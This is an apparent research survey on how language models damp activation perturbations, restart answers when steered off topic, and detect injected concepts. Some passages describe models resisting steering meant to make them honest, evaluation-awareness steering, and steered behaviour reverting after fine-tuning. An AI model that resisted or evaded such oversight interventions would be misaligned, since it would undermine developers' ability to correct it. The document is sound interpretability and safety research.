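A rising cosine between the disturbed and undisturbed residual streams is poor evidence that the network is correcting the disturbance, because the cosine would rise as the stream grew even if the injected vector stayed unchanged. Suppose the residual stream has length 2 and an experimenter adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The cosine between the disturbed and undisturbed streams is 0.89. If the stream then grows to length 10 and the injected vector is still at right angles to it with length 1, the cosine is 0.995.

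The decrease along the injected direction is stronger evidence of correction because it is measured in absolute terms. Growth elsewhere in the activation cannot cause it, so some later component must write in the opposite direction. The disturbance could still survive in other directions. The model could often tell which sentence had received the injection, so some information about the injection must have reached the output.

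The opposition between neighbouring layers, which also occurs in Llama 3, could cause the fading. Patrawala and colleagues report that this opposition strengthens roughly in proportion to what the previous layer writes, so the next layer might oppose an injected vector in the same way.

This opposition does not explain plateaus. Proportional damping reduces small and large shifts by the same fraction, which gives a shallower line rather than a flat stretch followed by a jump. Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent opposition in GPT-2 or Phi, though both families have plateaus. The fading of an injected direction and the flatness of a plateau may therefore have different causes.

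### Rival explanations

The interference account predicts that shifts spread over many features are damped the most and shifts along single features the least. The exponents above 2 support it. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's article objected that plateaus can be explained without this account, because a model that predicts well must give similar outputs for slightly different inputs, and a random direction barely overlaps with any direction the model uses. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between a random direction and any given direction is only about 0.016.

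This objection explains why random shifts have less effect than shifts along features, but not why a mixture of two features has less effect than either one alone, or why the same random shifts affect a synthetic activation more than a natural one. Heimersheim replied that correct behaviour is a reason to expect stability but does not explain how the model achieves it. He still thought the model needed some form of error correction, though not necessarily the kind that superposition requires.

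In a second account, plateaus result from the separation of meanings. This account builds on *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* by Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), later published as *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?* (2026). They calculated how much a network enlarges each small patch of its input space. Very wide networks with random weights treat all directions alike. Networks trained on simple two-class problems and on image classification enlarged the areas near the boundaries between classes. This makes inputs on opposite sides of a boundary easier to tell apart and leaves areas away from the boundary relatively compressed.

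If language models do something similar, they should damp a shift in any direction until it approaches a boundary between meanings. This fits the jump between dissimilar prompts, the barriers between natural activations, the separate basins for languages and the absence of plateaus before training. It may also fit the exponents. If the boundaries form a box whose walls are at right angles to the feature directions, a diagonal path to the corner is 41% longer than a straight path to a wall. Rounded corners would give an exponent between 2 and the value for a sharp-cornered box.

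The exponents therefore do not distinguish between these two accounts, and both could be true. A better test would be to train language models that must store different numbers of features and check whether the exponent rises with that number, as it did in the small denoising network. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also mention the possibility that natural activations occupy a thin, curved part of the space, and that later layers return nearby points to it without having any fixed feature directions.

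Normalization and saturation would damp disturbances less selectively. Normalization rescales the residual stream before each layer receives it, and also contributes to repair after ablation. Saturation means that a component's output stops changing once its input is high or low enough. In the simplest version of this account, neither the direction of a shift nor how natural the starting point is should matter much, but both do. Untrained models also have normalization, but their responses are almost linear.

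Shinkle and Heimersheim tested normalization more directly with a version of GPT-2 Large from which other researchers had removed it. The plateaus were almost unchanged. But this model was first trained with normalization and then trained further after the removal, so its MLP layers may have learned to do what normalization did before. Saturation is harder to rule out. Training could arrange many saturating neurons so that they flatten the response around natural activations, in which case saturation would be the mechanism behind one of the other accounts.

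### Components and purpose

The MLP layers of GPT-2 Large are necessary for its plateaus, but the largest gap is that these experiments have not shown which neurons cancel a disturbance, what those neurons respond to, or whether the same ones act on different texts. Backup heads and copy suppression are much better understood in this respect. The experiments also don't show whether removing a small set of neurons could eliminate the plateaus without harming ordinary predictions, as one would expect if a dedicated mechanism produced them.

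It is also unclear whether the damping helps a model predict text. Plateaus sharpen and performance improves with training and model size, but many other things change too. The damping would be useful under the interference account, but under the boundary account it could simply accompany the separation of meanings. Researchers could test this by training a model with a penalty on plateaus and comparing its predictions with those of an otherwise identical model. They would also need to measure how large the interference is during ordinary use, since a rotation of 40° may be far larger than anything the layers normally correct.

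## Recovery from steering in the middle of an answer

If later layers do not absorb a disturbance, it affects the text that the model writes. The model reads this text back as it produces each further word, which gives it another chance to recover. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) studied such recoveries. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability while being steered towards an SAE latent for human body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started a mostly relevant explanation of probability. A judge model gave the first attempt 0 points out of 100 and the second 75. The steering continued throughout, and the second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, a rule about how light bends.

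The researchers call this endogenous steering resistance (ESR), meaning recovery from irrelevant steering while the steering continues. Unlike the Hydra effect, in which later layers silently compensate for an earlier one, ESR takes place over many words and works partly through the text the model writes.

### How often models restart

McKenzie and colleagues used 38 practical questions, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet. For each question they chose SAE latents at random, after excluding the 100 latents most active in the model's normal answer and those with abstract labels. They steered at one layer on every token the model generated.

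Weak steering hardly changes an answer, and very strong steering turns it into gibberish. For each latent, the researchers therefore searched for the strength at which first attempts averaged 30 points. Individual attempts often scored far above or below this average, because answers tended to be either mostly relevant or completely derailed.

The judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divided each answer into attempts and scored each attempt. It counted a new attempt only if the model explicitly started over, with words such as "Let me try again." An answer counted as ESR if it contained a restart and the last attempt scored higher than the first.

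Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and 3.8% of the answers met the definition of ESR. The four smaller models (Llama-3.1-8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2) restarted in at most 1.2% of answers and had ESR rates below 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers, and the average score was 90.9.

Only about half of Llama-3.3-70B's restarts improved the answer. This is a low success rate, given that any increase in the score counted as an improvement. If both attempts were equally good on average, the second would still score higher up to half the time, and a restart presumably follows an unusually poor attempt, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. The 3.8% may therefore include some chance differences as well as clear recoveries like the one in the example.

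The rate also depends on steering strength. When the researchers used a common strength for all latents and varied it over ten levels, the ESR rate peaked at 1.0%, at a strength slightly below the usual threshold. Each level had about 226 answers, so the peak represents only about two. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the common strength, which was too high for some latents and too low for others.

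Other checks support the main result. Four other judge models rescored 1,000 answers, and any two judges agreed at least 90% of the time on whether an answer contained a restart. All of them found the most ESR in Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers also replaced the SAE directions with activations that the model produced when reading random Wikipedia titles. ESR still occurred in about ten of 278 answers (3.6%), so it does not seem to depend on how the steering vector is made.

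It is less clear why the largest model restarted more often. The models differ in training and architecture as well as size, and the researchers did not steer them all at the same depth. They steered Llama-3.3-70B 41% of the way through the network, at layer 33 of 80, and Llama-3.1-8B 59% of the way through. The 70B model's autoencoder came from layer 50, but they steered at layer 33 because the earlier layer gave clearer results. They suggest that earlier steering leaves more layers in which to correct the disturbance, so part of the difference between the two Llama models could come from steering depth.

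### Off-topic text as the trigger

A restart might depend on an internal signal that the steering has disturbed the model's activations, or the model might be responding to the off-topic words it has already written. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and gave them to the same model without steering as the beginning of its own answer, a technique called prefilling.

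| Condition | Answers | Restarted | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, 500 characters of off-topic text | 200 | 7.0% | about 95% |
| No steering, 1,100 characters | 192 | 13.5% | about 95% |
| No steering, 1,500 characters | 177 | 11.3% | about 95% |
| No steering, 2,000 characters | 109 | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steering throughout, same questions | not reported | 2–3% | about 50% |

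The unsteered model had only the text to respond to, so off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart. An internal signal could still contribute when steering is active. The restart may be a by-product of ordinary text prediction, since the human writing used in training includes many examples of people interrupting themselves to correct a mistake.

The difference in success rates suggests that steering continues to do harm after the restart. The difference in how often the model restarted is harder to interpret. The researchers chose questions that had produced long off-topic answers, which excluded questions where the steered model had restarted early. This helps to explain why the steered rate was only 2–3% here, compared with 7.4% in the main experiment. The lowest unsteered rate, 7.0%, is close to the rate in the main experiment, so it is uncertain whether removing the steering makes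 restarts more common.

If it does, one possible reason is surprise. Steering makes words about body positions more likely in the model's predictions, but without steering they would be unlikely in an answer about probability. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that language models represent how unexpected the latest token was, and that changing this representation changes how uncertain the model is about the next one. They did not study restarts, so the connection is a conjecture.

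In most cases, the unsteered model did not restart either. This fits *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), which found that language models often fail to correct errors in their own output, even when they correct the same errors presented by someone else. On one set of maths problems, models used 179.5% more correction phrases in response to external errors than to errors in their own text.

### Recovery without a spoken restart

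A model may also drift back to the question without announcing it, and the judge's rules miss such cases. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that rated any gradual return to the topic from 0 to 10, but its ratings were unreliable. A human rater gave an average of 3.3 to the answers that this judge had rated 8 or higher. Some had never left the topic, and others had only switched to another language. The researchers did not use these ratings, so the amount of silent recovery is unknown.

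Evidence from prefilling suggests that recovery could be substantial. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between harmless alternatives, such as indie games and blockbuster games. They kept the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's answer and let the model continue.

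When the inserted text looked like the model's reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted preference in 48.6% of cases. In 25% of cases it moved away but, when asked afterwards, answered that the text was its own. Across models, recognising inserted text was almost uncorrelated with resisting it. Differences in writing style mainly affected whether a model recognised the text as foreign, while a conflict with its usual preference mainly affected whether it resisted the text.

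These models were not steered, and returning to a stable preference differs from returning to a question. But a measure that counted only corrections the model stated would have missed many of these reversals. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues also caution that they cannot tell whether a model resists because it has identified the text as foreign or because it reverts to its usual preference.

### Staying on topic after the restart

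After restarting, the model still has to stay on topic while the steering pushes it away. The new text should help, because a model that has just written several sentences about probability is likely to keep writing about it. To measure this effect, McKenzie and colleagues compared three conditions for 447 ESR episodes in Llama-3.3-70B. A simpler judge scored only the relevance of the continuation, so the scores are not comparable with those in the main experiment.

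| What the judge scored | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Steered text with no prefix | 8.7 |
| Steered continuation of an on-topic prefix written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart, under steering | 54.5 |

The on-topic prefix raised the score by 21.8 points. The natural recovery scored 45.8 points higher than steered text without a prefix, so on-topic context accounts for about half of the later resistance. The researchers regard the other half as the main thing to explain.

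This half may be smaller than it appears, because all 447 episodes are successful recoveries. ESR requires the last attempt to score higher than the first, so the experiment selected the natural recoveries partly for their high scores. The continuations of the on-topic prefix were not selected this way.

Suppose second attempts score 10 or 60 with equal probability, whatever text comes before them, so that they average 35. If the first attempt scored 10 and an experimenter keeps only the second attempts that beat it, the average rises to 60. Comparing these with unselected continuations would show a difference of 25 points, even though the model was no better at resisting the steering after a restart. The selection in the real experiment was probably less extreme because scores varied more, but the published comparison does not correct for it.

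The length of the prefix could also matter. The prefix was as long as the whole passage after the restart, so it may already have covered much of the answer. That would have left little to explain when the steered continuation began, making it easier to drift off topic.

### The search for internal parts

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for SAE latents that contribute to restarts. They generated an unsteered answer to each of the 38 questions, then shuffled the answers so that each question had the wrong one. They searched for latents that distinguished the correct question-answer pairs from the shuffled ones and found 26 candidates. They then removed the contribution of all 26 while steering the model as before.

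| Condition | Answers | Restarts | ESR rate | Mean score of first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% | 26.3 |
| 26 selected latents removed | 4,875 | 5.5% | 2.8% | 27.4 |
| 26 random latents removed (three sets) | 14,450 | 7.9% | 4.2% | 27.1 |

Removing the selected latents cut restarts by 25% without lowering the quality of first attempts. Removing random latents that were active about as often and as strongly did not reduce restarts. The selected latents therefore seem to play a specific part in restarting, although three quarters of the restarts still occurred without them.

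The search and the test used the same 38 questions, so the researchers repeated the test on 20 new ones from subjects such as biology and history, with about 240 answers in each condition. The ESR rate was 5.0% (12 answers) with steering alone and 3.8% (nine answers) after they removed all 26 latents. This is a 24% reduction, although the researchers describe the reductions on the new questions as 30–45%. Restarts of any kind fell from 9.6% (23 answers) to 5.9% (14 answers). Both changes are in the expected direction but add little certainty.

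The researchers first called the 26 latents "off-topic detectors" but dropped the name after reviewer feedback. Only 14 were reliably more active on off-topic text than on on-topic text. Many had automatically generated labels that suggested other roles, such as document formatting or the end of a message, though such labels are often unreliable.

In the test on new questions, the researchers separately removed the 18 latents that were more active on off-topic text and the eight that were more active on on-topic text. Each removal reduced restarts by roughly half. If the set worked as a simple detector, only removing the first group should have had this effect. This is another reason the researchers claim only that the set contributes to restarts, not that it is a monitoring circuit. They have not traced what the latents respond to in earlier layers or how they influence the words "Wait,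 I made a mistake!"

The timing of the activity fits a role in recovery but does not establish one. In 146 successful recoveries, the latents were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in answers that had been correct from the start, and they were still 2.1 times as active after the restart. But the researchers had selected these latents by comparing relevant and irrelevant answers, so high activity on off-topic text is not surprising. Comparing these recoveries with off-topic answers in which the model never restarted would show whether the activity predicts a restart.

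### Prompting and training

An instruction had a much larger effect than removing the latents. McKenzie and colleagues added a sentence to each question that told the model to stop and return to the subject if it noticed it was going off topic. The share of Llama-3.3-70B's answers that contained a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the ESR rate rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. The effect was generally greater in larger models. About half of the restarts still improved the answer, so the instruction made the model try again more often but not more successfully.

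The researchers do not conclude that the instruction activates an existing monitoring process. It could simply make the model more likely to write restart phrases. Giving the same instruction without steering would help distinguish these possibilities. If the model restarted answers that had never gone off topic, that would suggest the instruction only makes the phrases more likely.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers had another model write answers that strayed from the question, admitted the mistake and then answered correctly. In one example, an explanation of how to add fractions turned into an account of Roman aqueducts. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on these answers, mixed with ordinary ones in proportions from 10% to 90%. They trained it only on the part from the correction onwards, so that it would not learn to go off topic.

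The model restarted more often under steering as the proportion of self-correction examples increased. The share of successful restarts did not change, even though the training data came from the same 38 questions. The model may have learned the wording of self-correction without becoming better at it, or the continuing steering may limit how good any second attempt can be. The training examples involved no steering, so the model never practised answering against it. The researchers suggest training under active steering as the next step.

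Training a model to report steering does not make it resistant either. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained several models to report when someone had injected a concept into their activations, then steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions. All five gave the wrong answer more often after the training. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because the original models often produced gibberish under strong steering, whereas the trained ones remained fluent and gave the wrong answer clearly.

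### Explanations for the remaining resistance

McKenzie and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the natural recoveries scored higher than on-topic context alone would predict:

- The text of the restart may be stronger context than ordinary on-topic text.
- Correcting itself may activate other processes in the model, perhaps involving the 26 latents.
- The model may use the steering itself as information about which direction to suppress.

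Selection of the successful cases is a further possibility, and more than one of these could be true.

Some indirect evidence supports the first explanation. *Self-Correction Bench* reports that inserting a word such as "But" or "However" makes models more likely to correct their own errors. G. and Lindsey found that each of five instruction-tuned models was more certain about the next token when reading its own answers than when reading the others' answers. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. In the matched-prefix experiment, the steered model wrote the natural recovery, while the prefix came from an unsteered run. The natural text may therefore have been more familiar to the steered model, though greater certainty need not mean greater relevance.

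The second explanation is difficult to separate from the first because a transformer's activations at each step depend only on the text so far and on any steering that the experimenter applies. A spontaneous restart can therefore affect later activations only through the text it adds. If an experimenter feeds the same text back into the model with the same steering at every token, the activations will be the same as in the original run, apart from rounding errors. Any process that a restart activates must therefore be activated by the text and the steering together.

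This makes a more decisive experiment possible. The researcher would collect both successful and failed restarts, cut each answer off shortly after the restart, and let the steered model write several new continuations. Because the new continuations would not have been chosen for their quality, this would remove the selection effect. The researcher would then compare continuations of four texts, scoring the same length of new text in each case:

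- the original answer up to the cut
- the same text without the restart phrase
- the same text without the off-topic first attempt
- an equally long on-topic passage from an unsteered answer

If the original text no longer had an advantage over the unsteered passage, selection would probably explain the earlier difference. If the advantage remained but disappeared when the restart phrase or the first attempt was removed, the removed text would be responsible for it.

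Two further changes would test the other explanations. Removing the 26 latents only after the restart would show whether they help keep the answer on topic. Switching the steering at that point to an equally strong vector for a different subject would test whether the model suppresses a particular direction. If it does, the new vector should pull the answer off topic more easily than the old one. If the on-topic text alone protects the answer, the two vectors should have about the same effect.

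### Steering as a safety tool

AE Studio's *Endogenous Steering Resistance*, an essay from the company where most of the paper's authors work, mentions using steering to reduce a model's awareness that it is being evaluated and to shape its persona during training. McKenzie and colleagues argue that resistance could protect a model against someone who manipulates its activations to produce harmful output. But it could also weaken steering meant to make a model more honest or cautious, because the model cannot distinguish between the two kinds of steering. The effect of the added instruction suggests that developers could increase resistance with a prompt and perhaps reduce it with a different one.

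The experiments do not show how large either effect would be in practice. Even in the most resistant model, fewer than 4% of steered answers met the definition of ESR. The researchers deliberately used steering that was irrelevant to the question, and excluded abstract latents because models struggle to recognise such steering as abnormal. Steering for safety often concerns abstract qualities such as honesty, which do not make an answer obviously off-topic. Restarts may therefore be rarer there, although silent resistance could still occur. The researchers list steering towards harmful content, honesty and behaviour under evaluation as open cases.

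The range of models and methods is also narrow. All five models come from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, and every experiment added a vector to the residual stream at a single layer. Editing attention heads or steering several layers at once might give different results. Newer models trained to reason step by step often correct themselves without steering, so a study of ESR in those models would first have to measure how often they restart when unsteered.

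A steered behaviour can also revert during later training. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined models in which steering had been built into the weights. Routine fine-tuning sometimes restored the original behaviour while leaving the changes to the weights in place. The mechanism is unknown and may be unrelated to recovery in the middle of an answer. Because developers cannot tell whether the steering still works just by checking that the edit is present, the paper recommends testing the behaviour again after any further training.

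## Detecting an injected concept

If a model resisted steering by detecting that its activations had been altered, it would need a mechanism for detecting the alteration. Some models can report such alterations, which suggests that they have one. But detecting an alteration doesn't by itself correct it, so a model that answers "Yes, I detect an injected thought" may be no harder to steer than one that detects nothing.

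### The injection experiment

Lindsey (2026) tested several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in October 2025. To make a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations after the same request about other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The vector was added to the model's activations from just before this question until the end of the answer.

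A judge model counted an answer as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect an injected thought and named the concept. The claim also had to come no later than the concept word. Without this timing rule, the tested model could have written about dust and inferred from its own text that something was wrong. This happened with injections in late layers. In one answer, the model denied detecting anything, mentioned "amphitheaters", and then wrote that this was odd.

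Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect an injected thought, although its true false-positive rate could still be up to about 3%.

Lindsey tested two simpler explanations for the reported detections. One was that an injection makes the model answer "yes" to everything, but the same vectors did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. The other was that the model claims a detection as a pretext for talking about dust. To remove the need for a pretext, the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, and the detection rate was still 18% in 50 trials.

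Lindsey does not conclude that the models have a general ability to observe themselves. Lindsey considers the most prosaic explanation to be a collection of separate circuits, each supporting one narrow ability and perhaps borrowing from circuits with other functions. For injected thoughts, one candidate is an anomaly detector that responds when activations differ from what the context would normally produce. Models don't encounter injected vectors during training, so such a detector must have developed for some other reason.

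Another of Lindsey's experiments supports the idea of separate circuits. Lindsey forced an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called it an accident, but did so less often when Lindsey had injected the "bread" vector at earlier tokens. The model therefore seems to compare its output with earlier activations. The injection had the strongest effect just over halfway through the network, and no such effect at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts.

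### The shift towards "yes" in smaller models

In Llama-3.1-8B, a general shift towards "yes" explains the entire yes-or-no result. Lindsey had ruled out such a shift in Opus 4.1. Hahami and colleagues found that, in one condition, an injection raised the logit for "YES", relative to "NO", by 3.19 when the model was asked about an injected thought and by 3.22 when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Without the second question as a control, the model would have appeared to detect injections with 97.3% accuracy.

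But a general shift towards answering "yes" cannot help a model identify which of ten sentences contains an injection. Llama-3.1-8B chose the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could do this only for injections in early layers, partly because the injected direction fades in later layers.

A model can also carry a signal that hardly shows in its answers. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter model while it read earlier text, then stopped the injection before asking about it. The probability of "Yes" was 0.3%, compared with 0.2% without an injection, but the signal was clearer in intermediate layers. Adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt raised the detection rate to 39.9%.

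### From the injected vector to the answer

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the path from injection to report in Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and found an average detection rate of 38%. The model detected garlic in every trial but never detected 63 of the concepts, including silk.

The false-positive rate was 0% with the standard prompt, but this figure covers only trials numbered 1 to 10. The trial number appears in the prompt, and "Trial 30" reliably made the model report a thought about apples when nothing had been injected. Framing the exchange as a story also produced false reports.

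Detection does not seem to depend only on how far a concept vector points along a direction that promotes "yes". If it did, a vector that raised the logit for "Yes" by 2 would lower it by 2 when reversed, so at most one of the two directions could trigger detection. Macar and colleagues tested this by subtracting one concept vector from another and injecting the difference in both directions. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of cases for pairs of concepts that the model often detected, and in 3.2% of cases for pairs that it rarely detected.

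They also took the average difference between often-detected and rarely detected concepts as the single direction most likely to carry the detection signal. When they replaced an often-detected concept's component along this direction with a rarely detected concept's component, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they instead kept the original component and replaced the rest of the vector, detection fell to 44.4%, so the signal does not lie in one direction. These tests rule out a simple linear link, but not a more complicated shift that would also affect unrelated questions.

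To find which components detection depends on, Macar and colleagues replaced the outputs of one layer at a time with their averages from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 45 had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Replacing whole attention layers had little effect. They examined the MLPs using transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate an MLP layer with many sparse features.

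Researchers found two kinds of feature. "Gates", mostly in layers 45 to 61, promote the answer "No". They are most active when there is no injection, and an injection in either direction weakens them. "Evidence carriers", most common just after the injection layer, become more active as the injection grows stronger, and they suppress the gates. Some evidence carriers respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the injected concept is "granite", while others respond to interjections in informal text.

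A gate can respond to injection in both directions even if each carrier that feeds it responds to only one. Suppose a gate has a resting activity of 10. One carrier subtracts 3 for each unit of injection in one direction, and another subtracts 3 for each unit in the opposite direction. An injection of 2 units in either direction then lowers the gate's activity to 4.

The signal therefore reaches the answer by weakening a default "No". Interventions on both kinds of feature support this account:

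| Intervention | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Return up to 200 gates to their values without an injection | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| Return 441,000 evidence carriers to their values without an injection | 38.6% | 13.8% |
| Copy the gates' values from an injected run into a run without an injection | about 0% | up to 25.1% |
| Copy the carriers' values in the same way | about 0% | about 10.5% |

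Removing all the carriers' responses also roughly doubled the most important gate's activity during an injection. The gates are a compact and fairly well-tested part of the account, but the carriers are so numerous that it describes them mainly as a population. The role of attention remains unclear.

The base version of Gemma, which had not been trained as an assistant, claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and about as often in trials with one. Layer 45 had no special role in this model. The paper calls the circuit absent in base models, but its measurements show that the main gate still responds, though much more weakly. The transcoders used to examine the base model were trained on the finished one, so they may describe the base model less accurately.

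Saved versions of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, show that the ability appears during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Before DPO, when the model had been trained on example answers, it claimed to detect an injection 11.5 percentage points less often when there was one than when there was not. After DPO, it claimed to detect one 9.8 points more often when there was one. Repeating DPO with randomly assigned preferences produced almost no such difference. Since the preference data contained no injections, the detector looks like a by-product of learning something else, but the researchers do not know what.

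**Naming the concept.** The model detected concepts best when they were injected in middle layers, but named them more accurately when they were injected in later layers. To measure naming separately, Macar and colleagues prefilled the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought. Returning the gates to their normal values reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%, but reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. The model can therefore retain information about the concept while denying that it detects anything.

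The paper reports that two interventions raised detection rates by 53 and 75 percentage points. The smaller gain came from removing the direction associated with refusing harmful requests. At a lower injection strength, this raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but it also raised false positives from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers suggest that training models to deny having thoughts also suppresses accurate reports.

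The larger gain, 74.7 points, came from a constant vector trained on 400 concepts and tested on 100 others, with no false positives. This vector contains a direction that promotes "yes" and partly bypasses the main gate. The model's detection of prefilled text fell from 36.3% to 16.1%, so the vector did not make it better at recognising interference in general.

### The attention-head study

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter task that needs no judge model. The researchers gave a model ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with that token's label or "none", and only its first output token counted. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families averaged between 44% and 66% accuracy on trials with an injection. These figures are favourable because the researchers had selected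 concepts that each model located well.

False positives were much more common than in Gemma 3 27B. The models wrongly named a position in 10.6% to 37.2% of trials without an injection, averaged over six kinds of label. For Llama with digits in shuffled order, the rate was 86.7%.

Zou and colleagues searched for attention heads that control the answer. In each model, they selected 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers that affect whether the model reports a position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer that affect which position it reports. They then set the gate heads to their outputs from an injection at one token and the router heads to their outputs from an injection at another. The model named the router heads' token in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' token in 3% to 5%. Restoring the gate heads to their normal outputs suppressed reports even when the router heads still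 carried the position.

Like Macar and colleagues, Zou and colleagues found that one part of the model affects whether it reports a change and another supplies the details. In Zou and colleagues' study, however, the details are a location instead of a concept. The two studies' "gates" also work differently. Macar and colleagues' gates promote "No" until an injection weakens them, whereas Zou and colleagues define gate heads only by their effect on the report.

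The studies also attribute detection to different components. Macar and colleagues found that no single head was critical, but Zou and colleagues searched for groups of heads and did not study MLPs. Their task also places the injection at an earlier token, so attention has to carry the information to the answer. In Lindsey's procedure, the injection continues through the answer, so an MLP can respond to it there. Each account could therefore be correct for its own task, which would fit Lindsey's suggestion of several narrow circuits.

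### The anomaly-detection objection

Detecting unusual activity does not require introspection. According to Zou and colleagues, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that the reports are consistent with generic anomaly detection. Singh and colleagues would want evidence of a second-order process, one that represents the model's own states and can be distinguished from its ordinary processing.

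Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if the model's report meets Lindsey's criteria. The report must be accurate, depend on the state it describes, and do so internally instead of through text the model has already written. It must also involve some internal recognition of the state. An impulse to write "dust" would not be enough, but recognising that something about "dust" does not fit the context could be. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since the same circuit could satisfy Lindsey's criteria without being the separate process that Singh and colleagues ask for.

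The evidence suggests that the detector is selective rather than generic, which matters for whether it counts as a sensor. In Opus 4.1, random vectors triggered reports in only nine of 100 trials, even when they were much stronger than concept vectors needed to be. In Zou and colleagues' task, random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors produced below-chance accuracy. The difference in the gate heads' responses to well-located and poorly located concepts came mainly from how closely the heads' attention matched the change, and less from the size of the change.

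A steered model may sometimes report an anomaly because the steering makes the text of the prompt look improbable, rather than because the model checked its internal states. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, whose work Macar and colleagues cite, proposed this explanation and found that it could account for some of the detections, but not all.

### Detection without resistance

Training can make detection much more reliable. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models to report injected concepts. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections of new concepts, up from 7.9% before training, with no false positives. Yet the trained models were less able to resist steering, which, as described earlier, led them to wrong answers more often than before training.

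Fonseca Rivera and Africa's analysis of Gemma 2 9B suggests why a model can detect an injection without counteracting it. After an injection at layer 28, the change in the residual stream gradually turned towards one direction shared by all concepts. Its cosine with that direction rose from about 0.2 to 0.75 by the last layer. Adding the predicted final change directly at the last layer made the model answer "yes" as often as the full injection did. They conclude that the model turns this signal into a verbal report but does not feed it back in a way that counteracts the steering.

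The experiment shows that good detection is not enough to make a model resist steering, but not that detection itself makes a model easier to steer, because the training also damaged the models. Gemma's score on a school-level maths test fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1% before training. A fairer comparison would use models given a similar amount of fine-tuning on a task unrelated to detection.

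To correct a disturbance, a monitor would need a connection from its sensor to parts of the network that can oppose the disturbance. The known detection circuits lead to output words such as "yes" or to a position label. Their signals are also poorly suited to cancelling an injected vector. Many different concepts suppress the same gates in Gemma 3 27B, so a weakened gate indicates that something is unusual but not which direction to subtract. Information about the concept remains elsewhere in the model, but nobody has shown that the model uses it for correction.

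The damping of small disturbances also seems to follow a different pattern from detection. Later layers damp random shifts more than shifts along meaningful directions, but models detect concept vectors more readily than random ones. If the detector controlled the damping, the layers should most strongly damp the disturbances it detects best. The comparison is only suggestive, because the results come from different models and tasks.

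Such a sensor could more plausibly help the model restart an off-topic answer, since it could trigger "Let me try again" without identifying the injected direction. But off-topic text can trigger a restart by itself, so the sensor may be unnecessary. To test whether it contributes, researchers could look for similar gates in Llama-3.3-70B and hold them at their normal values during steering. If the sensor helps trigger restarts, the model should then restart less often after equally irrelevant text.

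## Training that holds itself at the edge of instability

In this case, the training process regulates itself, not the finished model. It holds steady the sharpness, which measures how strongly the training loss curves. The case belongs with the others because researchers observed a puzzling regularity and, within about two years, found a quantitative explanation for it.

### Step size and the stability limit

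Training changes a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples. In gradient descent, the simplest method, each step calculates the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

In practice, training usually computes the gradient from a small random batch of examples. Most research on this subject uses all the examples at every step, which removes the randomness.

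A step can overshoot. Suppose that a network has a single weight, and that its loss is ½ × curvature × error², where the error is the distance from the best value. The gradient is then curvature × error, so each step multiplies the error by a fixed factor:

new error = (1 − step size × curvature) × old error

For a step size of 0.02, this gives:

| Curvature | Factor | Effect of each step |
|---|---|---|
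| 25 | 0.5 | The error halves |
| 75 | −0.5 | The weight overshoots and lands half as far away on the other side |
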